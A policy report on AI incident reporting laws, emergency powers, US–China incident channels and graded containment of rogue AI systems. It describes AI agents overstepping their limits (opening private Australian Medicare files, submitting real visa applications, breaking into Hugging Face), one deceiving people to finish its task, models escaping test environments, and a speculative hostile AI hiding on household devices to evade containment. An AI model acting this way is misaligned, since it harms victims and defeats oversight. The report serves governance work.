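Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine a plant or cut off its electricity. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator took part from the start. Plants probably reduced their pollution because they expected this regulator to see accurate reports and act on them. An AI developer has much less reason to change if only its own board reads the audit and the accord has no penalties.

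METR took no fee, but it described pressure that came from needing developers to keep inviting outsiders in. Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove that pressure. Under Gujarat's new rules, a plant could not dismiss its auditor over an unfavourable report. An auditor of an AI developer would have similar protection only if it had a right to enter without the developer's invitation.

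## Reporting incidents to governments and the people affected

Auditors see only part of what happens inside an AI company, so governments and victims mostly depend on developers to tell them when an agent has gone wrong, and in 2026 they often waited months to hear.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A member might discover, for example, that a faulty software service gives its test agents a route to the internet.

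- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The company might warn its competitors about the fault before any agent uses it.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. The company might have to file one if an agent used the fault to break into a hospital's network.
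- Incident response is the work of containing the incident, repairing the damage and recovering. Staff would stop the agent, cancel the passwords it stole and close the route.

A government can receive a report and still be unable to act on it. The Forum therefore advises institutions to build their capacity to respond while they introduce reporting duties.

Since March 2025, the Forum's members have shared information under a voluntary agreement that covers weaknesses in models, threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. An agent that exceeds its limits does not clearly fit any of these categories, although the Forum counts "model autonomy" as a dangerous capability.

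The Forum wants compulsory reporting to have precise criteria, deadlines that leave time for analysis, and no general duty to report near-misses. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from light duties. The concern about criteria is still reasonable, because many trivial reports could hide a serious one. The argument about deadlines is weaker. A company may know within an hour that its agent broke into a server but need weeks to find out why, so a regulator can ask for a short notice first and a full report later.

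### How long each step took in 2026

A delay in reporting can have three parts. The first lasts from the event until its detection, while the developer does not know about it. The second lasts from detection until notification, while the developer knows but the victim may not. The third begins at notification, when the victim can first start a repair with the developer's help.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to repair |
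|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | 72 days | Less than two weeks | Anthropic said by 9 October that the activity had stopped |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | One to three months | Up to about seven weeks | Unclear; a government review had finished by 10 November |
| US visa applications, May and August | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October | Anthropic said by 9 October that the activity had stopped |
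| Google's breach of three companies, May | About four months | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic supplied the 72-day figure for the police tip, which puts detection on 28 September. Hoefer (2026) says in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the company notified the police in early October. Nearly all of the delay therefore came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

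An OpenAI agent sent to collect public health data in Australia entered three government websites and opened private files containing general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, and its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The company notified the government in September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a low-level public inbox. About a week earlier, when the government had not yet been formally told, the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

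In the visa case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a department official's count, reported by Axios, of one application in May and 19 in August. The department therefore learned of the first application more than four months after it was submitted and of the others between five and ten weeks after, and it processed none of them.

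Google's figure is the least certain because TechRadar gives it as the time Google took to "confirm" the breach, which the company may have suspected earlier.

These cases show the limits of a legal deadline. If a rule had given Anthropic 72 hours from detection, the Philadelphia police would have heard at most several days sooner, though Australia could have heard several weeks sooner. A deadline that starts at detection also gives a company no reason to search harder for incidents, since it has less to report if it notices less. Legislators could reduce this problem by counting from when the company should have known about the incident.

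Delay also matters to people who had nothing to do with the agent. If an agent finds a weakness in a hospital's network, a criminal may find it too while the hospital waits for a warning. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if those figures are rough, a warning that arrives months later is too late to prevent such an attack.

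Companies' own reports do not give a complete count either. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers found them. An executive writing in TechRadar puts the true number for July to October at more than 80, compared with the roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed.

### What the laws require

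The table compares the main reporting rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
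| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
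| Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 | Misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents | Not yet set | Not yet set | "Significant penalties" | No, the government plans a bill for 2027 |

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident matters more than its 15-day deadline. Nobody died or was injured in the four incidents above, so the law probably did not require a report on any of them. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore break into a government website by accident and never have to report it to California.

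Australia's plan would close this gap by requiring reports of misaligned behaviour even if it caused no injury. HeadTopics says OpenAI's agent broke no existing Australian law. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to do so.

California may also expand its incident reporting rules. Experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended this on 18 November, after dozens of cases in which models had escaped their test environments. The proposals, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), are not yet law.

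Federal legislation could replace the state rules. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill under which the largest developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, so its effect would depend heavily on what counted as "major". The bill is an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

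In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory reporting to Congress might attract enough votes in both parties to override a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. He calls the evidence less clear than for measures such as protecting models from theft.

The three laws in the table require developers to report incidents to governments, but not to the police force or hospital that their agent deceived or broke into. Data protection laws may require developers to notify victims when an agent exposes personal information. Otherwise, victims depend on the developer choosing to warn them, a contract requiring it, or an official passing the warning on. If the victim is in another country, the warning may have to pass through two governments.

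### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; Emil Michael of the defence department; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

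The task force has 120 days to make recommendations. If that period began when the task force was created, it ends on 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February.

The task force first acted in response to the visa applications. In a statement reported by Axios on 9 October, it told AI companies to disclose and remedy incidents. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, and its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

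The statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement. Events over the following week also made it less clear that reporting was compulsory:

- On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting, which did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael took on the job of building a system through which developers would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices, which ask companies to report voluntarily.
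- On 17 October Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

The October statement is therefore better understood as a political demand than as a reporting law. Officials planned to back it with existing laws. Kupor said the task force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the financial markets regulator, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Legal experts doubt that applying existing laws will be easy, because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the approach to cause conflicts over who pays.

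The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that companies agreed with the task force in December, and none of those dates concerns incident reporting.

### Candour and accountability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. In a small example of this problem, the police in Philadelphia criticised Anthropic for a delay that the company's own disclosure had revealed.

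Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in claims from victims. If the company stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being found out and paying the same claims plus a $1 million fine. These figures are invented, except for the fine, which is the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

- Expected cost of reporting: $10 million.
- Expected cost of silence: 0.2 × ($10 million + $1 million) = $2.2 million.

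Staying silent is much cheaper than reporting. Reporting would cost less only if the fine exceeded $40 million. If auditors raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough. A government could also lower the cost of reporting by protecting companies that come forward. The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which also lead companies to report.

At a Super Intelligence Force meeting on 12 November, officials urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this to Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed official and called it a shift from the threats made in October.

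Accounts differ on whom the liability relief is for. Shorouk News says it is meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies attacked because AI overwhelms their defences. It quotes a passage about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits victims better than developers. CNA likewise reports a discussion of how banks, energy companies and other providers of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

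The case for protecting those who report incidents from penalties is stronger for victims than for developers. A hospital with reasonable defences could do little about an agent that overwhelmed them, and its report may help other hospitals. A developer had more power to prevent the incident, so excusing it would remove one of its reasons to be careful. Even if a federal agency chooses not to penalise either one, victims can still sue, and a company's lawyers may still advise it to write as little as possible.

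Legislators can protect incident reports without excusing the conduct they describe. For example, a law could stop a court from using a report as evidence but let the victim prove the same facts from server logs. The victim could still bring a claim, and the company would lose less by reporting frankly. The approach in Australia's review would instead give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. The Australian government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Together, these measures would reward prompt reporting and still punish the worst cases, but the protection will have to be large enough to outweigh the temptation to stay silent.

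### Near-misses and the example of aviation

Near-misses are easier to discuss frankly because there is usually no victim who could sue. They can also reveal a fault before it does harm. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

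The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report a mistake in confidence. NASA removes their names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish anyone, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations do not qualify.

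AI researchers and industry disagree about how near-misses should be reported. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends that reporting regimes cover near-misses and encourage candid, early reports, as Hoefer describes. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to leave near-misses to voluntary exchanges, because companies may share less if an admission triggers a legal duty. Aviation's near-miss scheme supports part of each position. It is voluntary, as the Forum would like, but it is also a permanent public institution with legal protection, which goes well beyond an agreement among six companies.

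Pilots can trust NASA with their mistakes because it has no power to punish them, and that feature of the aviation system would be hard to copy. NIST is in a similar position with AI developers, but the Super Intelligence Force is designing the federal reporting process. One of its leaders heads the FTC, which has been preparing possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. Developers may hesitate to admit mistakes to people who might sue them.

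Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft but only a few companies train frontier models. If a report described 1,200 agents exchanging messages through an internal software service, experts could probably guess which company wrote it. Developers may therefore need legal protection more than pilots do.

Employees could still benefit from a confidential channel for reporting incidents. For example, a warning from someone on the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May 2026 might have led other developers to check their own systems, even if OpenAI had decided not to report.

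Organisations that use AI agents also have information that developers lack. A developer can see what its agent asked a hospital's system to do, but only the hospital can see what the system did next. TechRadar therefore recommends that businesses publish their own near-misses, which a scheme open only to developers would leave out.

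## Declaring an emergency and coordinating between countries

When a government learns of a serious AI incident, from the company's report or from a victim, someone has to decide whether to treat it as an emergency. Many governments have general emergency powers they could use, but few have decided who would judge the evidence about an AI system or how much evidence would justify using those powers.

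### Who could declare an AI emergency

Under a 1976 law, the US president can declare a national emergency over almost any threat and then use special powers that Congress has written into other laws. Australian law lets the governor-general declare one on the prime minister's advice. Neither law mentions or excludes AI, so both countries could probably declare an AI emergency today. It is less clear who would be responsible for telling their leaders that one had begun. The Super Intelligence Force is building a system to receive reports of breaches, but someone would still have to decide which reports describe an emergency.

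Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, explains that the Australian government assigns each listed hazard to a minister and a department, but AI is not on the list. Officials might therefore fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, which the cybersecurity minister leads. These cover events that affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of those, and the cyber plan would bring in the wrong experts.

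The gap is probably narrower than Grundy and Sadler suggest. The OpenAI agent that opened private files on Australian government websites in June 2026 breached confidentiality, so the cyber arrangements could have covered it. Those arrangements fit less well when an agent copies itself onto servers it has rented, because it has not broken into anything.

Grundy and Sadler want a dedicated plan that settles who can restrict access to a model, pause a service or ask a data centre to cut off an agent. Officials would meet and rehearse with AI developers and data centre operators before a crisis. The plan would also need direct contacts abroad, especially in the United States, because an Australian declaration cannot by itself stop an agent that runs on American servers.

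China comes closest to such a plan, since its national emergency plan names AI security and its guidelines define levels of severity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using information published by the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Emergency response and exercises between countries were also conspicuously weak, although the assessment would have missed any plans that governments keep secret.

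Governments could decide in advance what evidence would activate their emergency powers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, recommends automatic "trigger" conditions, with courts and public scrutiny to prevent abuse. It doesn't specify the conditions. A good trigger would be quick for officials to check, such as an agent still running on outside computers an hour after its developer tried to stop it. A trigger that depended on what the agent intended could take weeks to verify.

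### A rule for deciding when to act

Whoever has the authority needs a way to compare the danger with the cost of the response. A simple rule is to act when:

*p × q × L > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *q* is the chance that the action works, *L* is the loss it would avoid and *C* is the cost of acting.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that copies of a dangerous agent are running in a group of data centres. Shutting the data centres for a day would cost businesses $2 billion. If the agent is there, the shutdown would have a 50% chance of stopping it and preventing $100 billion of damage. These figures are invented.

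- Expected benefit: 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $5 billion.
- Cost: $2 billion.

The government should act, even though the alarm is probably false. The same rule gives the lowest value of *p* that justifies an action, which is *C* ÷ (*q* × *L*). Cheaper actions need much less evidence:

| Action | Cost | Chance it works | Lowest *p* that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the data centres to search for the agent | $10 million | 10% | 0.1% |
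| Suspend all accounts that resemble the agent's | $200 million | 30% | About 0.7% |
| Shut the data centres for a day | $2 billion | 50% | 4% |

A government could therefore start with a search and move to stronger measures as the evidence improves. This is a reason to define several levels of emergency, each with its own trigger.

### Why the rule is hard to use

Nobody has a record of past AI emergencies from which to calculate *p*. In the example, the developer might estimate 1%, an intelligence agency 5% and an outside expert 20%. The average, about 9%, is enough to justify the shutdown, but it gives the three estimates equal weight. If officials trusted only the developer, which probably knows the most about the agent, they would leave the data centres running. However, the developer also has a commercial reason to understate the danger.

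Irreversible harm causes a different problem, because *L* has no sensible dollar value if the agent might permanently end human control. Setting *L* at $1,000 trillion would justify the shutdown at a probability of one in 250,000, which no official could distinguish from zero during a crisis. A government that followed the rule literally would keep shutting down data centres over faint suspicions, and companies might stop cooperating. But leaving the worst outcomes out of *L* would ignore the main reason for having the plan.

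The rule also compares acting now with never acting, when officials could wait for better evidence. Suppose that six hours of investigation would show for certain whether the threat is real. Acting immediately has a net expected benefit of $5 billion − $2 billion = $3 billion. If the government waits, it pays for a shutdown only if the threat is real, but the agent has had longer to spread. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 40%, waiting is better:

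0.1 × (0.4 × $100 billion − $2 billion) = $3.8 billion

If it falls to 20%, waiting is worth only $1.8 billion and the government should act at once. The break-even point is 32%. Officials therefore need to know how quickly the chance to stop the agent is shrinking, and that rate may be as uncertain as *p*.

Finally, the answer depends on whose losses a government counts. If only $10 billion of the damage would fall on the country with the data centres, its expected benefit from the shutdown is $0.5 billion, well below the $2 billion cost. A government that considered only its own citizens would not order the shutdown, although the world as a whole would gain from it. Other countries would have to share the cost or persuade it to act, and they could do neither unless it told them about the threat.

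### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China included AI in their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

The two governments described the agreement in similar terms. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as announcing "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", along with a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House's version differed mainly in using "SI" instead of "AI".

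Most details of what the channel might cover come from the American side or from reports of the negotiations. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a pre-summit proposal for each government to warn the other of a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, and to say when an autonomous system had done something the other might mistake for an attack. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also wanted to share ways of testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

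The most persuasive reason for the channel is that one country may wrongly believe another has attacked it. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and may assume that Washington ordered it. A quick message could explain that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company was stopping the agent.

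China would need a reason to believe the message, because a real attacker could send the same one. Technical details would help. If Washington named the servers and said when the agent would stop, China could check both claims.

The American government would also have to know about the intrusion. An attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely source until 20 July. A hotline would have been of little use during those nine days.

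The public statements do not define an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, mainly handle economic policy. A warning might reach military and cyber commanders too late unless the channel also connects them.

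The White House had said the dialogue's next meeting would take place by November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, but it is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go further than the November 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

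However, no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that AI should always remain under human control. The two governments have not defined a "major" operation or said how either could verify the other's compliance.

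### What the response to Chernobyl suggests

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The convention settles several points that the US–China channel leaves open. A country must give notice if an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. It must say what happened, where and when, and send further information as it becomes available. Each country names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. Messages can go directly to the affected countries or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency existed before the convention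 and gave governments somewhere to negotiate.

An AI agreement could copy the contact points and the requirement to send basic facts first from the rules on nuclear accidents. The trigger for giving warning would be harder to copy. Radiation is measurable, and Swedish readings exposed the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union announced it. An AI agent may leave no sign of where it came from, so a government that stayed silent would have a better chance of escaping notice. Unlike a reactor, an agent might also run in several countries at once, and each could expect another to give the warning.

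Military secrecy limits both arrangements. The convention makes notification voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI, even though a military system's mistake is especially likely to look like an attack.

### What the COVID-19 declaration suggests

No international official has the authority to declare an AI emergency. In health, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts. In January 2020 the committee was divided over COVID-19 and did not recommend a declaration. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. At the time, WHO's rules had only one level of emergency, so the director-general could not issue an intermediate warning while the experts disagreed.

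The declaration allowed WHO to recommend measures but not to enforce them, and countries responded differently. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, while China imposed strict quarantines. Officials counted more than 7 million deaths during the pandemic, and estimates of the full toll are several times higher. Declaring an international AI emergency would not be enough unless governments had agreed beforehand what each would do.

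An AI emergency is easier to handle than a pandemic in one way, because a developer can often stop its own agent if it learns of the problem in time. In other ways it is harder. Laboratories anywhere could build a test for the virus once scientists had published its genetic sequence, but investigators might need information that only the developer has to recognise an escaped agent. WHO also had about a month between China's first report of the outbreak and the declaration, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within three days.

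### Whether a crisis could make cooperation possible

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments may not agree on strong international AI rules until after a crisis. The United States sees little reason to restrict its own companies by treaty, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models and training. A crisis could change this by giving governments more to lose from inaction and weakening those who usually block agreements.

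The argument is partly based on three past crises. The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter international banking rules because it hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain reorganised its cyber response afterwards, but the attack led to few international rules because no institution was responsible for making them. COVID-19 led to much less cooperation than its scale warranted, partly because governments disputed its origin and blamed one another.

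An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the 2008 financial crisis. If an American AI agent damaged Chinese hospitals, China would bear the harm, and the two governments might disagree about whether it was deliberate. Three cases are also too few to show how often a crisis leads to cooperation.

The paper's proposals are useful even if its main argument is wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues want officials to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now, in separate parts that they can combine to suit the crisis. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it. They eventually did so without a sudden disaster, which suggests that prepared texts can help whenever the politics change.

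The agreements would include "red lines", risks that governments have agreed are unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a response planned in advance. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for instance, governments might have to share what they knew about the threat. Wilkinson and colleagues also want government AI safety institutes to have formal emergency roles and to send joint teams of experts across borders. They suggest starting with allies that already share intelligence, which is practical but could leave China out of the response to an incident involving its own systems.

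The US–China channel came six months after the paper and followed incidents that did little lasting damage. Governments can therefore agree on limited cooperation without a catastrophe, but the channel is much weaker than the binding rules Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind.

### The scientists' call for an international body

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI with strong hacking abilities. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of significant security incidents, which the public should eventually be able to read. The scientists say voluntary commitments like the White House accord are not enough.

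They also want developers to begin by "air-gapping" frontier models, or keeping them on computers with no connection to outside networks. This would have prevented the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, in which the agents had open internet access. But developers would learn less about how an agent behaves with a real connection, so they would still face that risk when they eventually gave it one.

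The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The act gives the EU authority over companies that offer models there, but it cannot require the American or Chinese government to warn anyone. The proposed register could help investigators see that two incidents had the same cause, but governments would still need a quick way to warn each other and someone with the authority to declare an emergency.

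## Shutting down dangerous systems and keeping institutions working

Once a government has declared an emergency, responders have to decide how much to switch off. Stopping one company's agents might inconvenience a few thousand customers, but cutting off a country's networks would also stop card payments, food deliveries and access to hospital records. Anyone planning a shutdown that large also has to plan how people will pay for things, get medical care and eat while the networks are down.

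### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher proposes matching the size of the shutdown to the size of the incident. His measures are for emergencies in which people can still regain control, though with heavy losses.

To operate worldwide, an AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity, along with factories and robots to make and maintain its hardware. Containment means taking some of these away. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt everyone else.

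| Class | How far it reaches | Against a hostile AI system | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, sending other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast agents can act, human approval at set points |
| 1 | Many data centres or whole networks | Cutting network links, denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separating national networks |
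| 2 | Power and industrial production | Shutting down critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

In his view, a government should move up a class only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the next measure would cause. Class 2 could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he reserves it for an AI system that is about to end human control. He would first require very reliable evidence and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that such evidence may not be available quickly. This is a serious weakness in the scheme, because leaders would have very little time to reach the certainty the decision requires.

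The steps between the classes are also uneven. Gruetzemacher expects an incident too large for measures at one data centre to usually involve copies of the system in many places. The response might then have to go straight from one building to a national network. Officials who had planned to escalate gradually would face their hardest decision early.

### Why accidents and adversaries need different measures

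Some accidents happen because automated systems react to one another too quickly. Suppose thousands of purchasing agents see the price of computing power rise and all rush to buy more, which raises the price again. Interrupting the buying stops the spiral, because none of the agents is trying to keep it going. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit breakers for accidents, similar to those already used in nuclear reactors and power grids. Engineers set up the breakers in advance, they act automatically, and operators can reset them quickly. A breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

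A hostile AI system would adapt to the limit. It could learn to stay just below it, or wait for the reset and try again. For this case, Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, in which each step is more severe than the last and needs approval from someone more senior. Responders keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

How far responders need to escalate depends on how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. A very capable system that has just escaped is vulnerable because it depends on a few computers that responders can identify. A swarm of much weaker agents can be harder to remove once it has copied itself across cloud services and home devices.

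Responders would have to work out early which kind of incident they faced, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how. The incidents of July 2026 would have been hard to classify. The UK AI Security Institute's agent, for example, deceived people to finish its assigned task. A cautious team could combine the two approaches by letting an automatic breaker stop the activity at once and resetting it only after investigators understood the cause.

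His category of accidents also includes a gradual loss of human influence, which might never trip a circuit breaker.

### Removing the threat before restoring service

Containment stops an AI system from acting, but the system may still exist. If responders reconnect the network too soon, they face the same problem again, as OpenAI did on a small scale when it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026.

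Gruetzemacher describes how a hostile system might prepare for containment by hiding parts of itself on ordinary household devices. A small program would monitor the news and reassemble the system when governments began to lift restrictions. This scenario is speculative, and he says that running a large model this way might be very slow. But it shows why seeing no activity on a network would not prove that the threat was gone.

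After an accident, removing the cause may only require disabling the mechanism agents used to coordinate. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while engineers check them. Against a hostile system, governments could replace the affected computers and network equipment. This would make it almost certain that the system was gone, but he doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the damage was already close to existential.

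Searching longer makes a second outbreak less likely, but every extra day without networks or power adds to the harm from the shutdown. Recovery must then repair the damage from both the outbreak and the shutdown. Gruetzemacher would judge it partly by its speed and partly by whether people still have a working government and the freedom to change course.

### Global options against a rogue AI system

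Switching off a few data centres would not stop an AI system that had already spread around the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

| Option | What it would damage | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics | Power grids, telephones and computers across whole countries | Buildings would protect many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate |
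| Shutting down the global internet | Banking, traffic control, public safety and military systems | The internet has no central off switch, and a capable AI system might find other routes |
| Releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power | Computers that the programs spread through, especially if people lost control of them | The idea is speculative, and restrictions that kept the programs safe might leave them too weak |

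The pulse could also do more harm to people than to the AI system. If the system survived on protected machines, people would have destroyed the power and communications they needed to fight it. An internet shutdown has a similar drawback, because even a successful one would only contain the system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, though the specialised programs look somewhat more promising than the others. Combining them might constrain the AI system more, but he thinks even that might not be enough. He argues that governments should coordinate before a crisis and that preventing this situation matters more than any available remedy.

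Vermeer's pessimism applies to the most extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, and says they would probably be better if responders knew where the system was running. Gruetzemacher adds that even an incomplete network shutdown could disrupt an AI system, although the system would probably keep spreading. Gruetzemacher was one of the peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

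### Who can order a data centre to switch off

A company can turn off its own computers, and some developers voluntarily paused training in 2026. Forcing a company to turn them off requires both legal authority and a way to cut the power.

Texas has both, but for power shortages. Under Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, data centres and other large users must accept power cuts when the grid runs short, Utility Dive reports. Large users are those that need at least 75 megawatts. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid, orders the cuts. Sites that connect after 31 December 2025 must also have equipment for disconnecting them remotely, and some people in the industry call the law the "Kill Switch Bill", according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6*.

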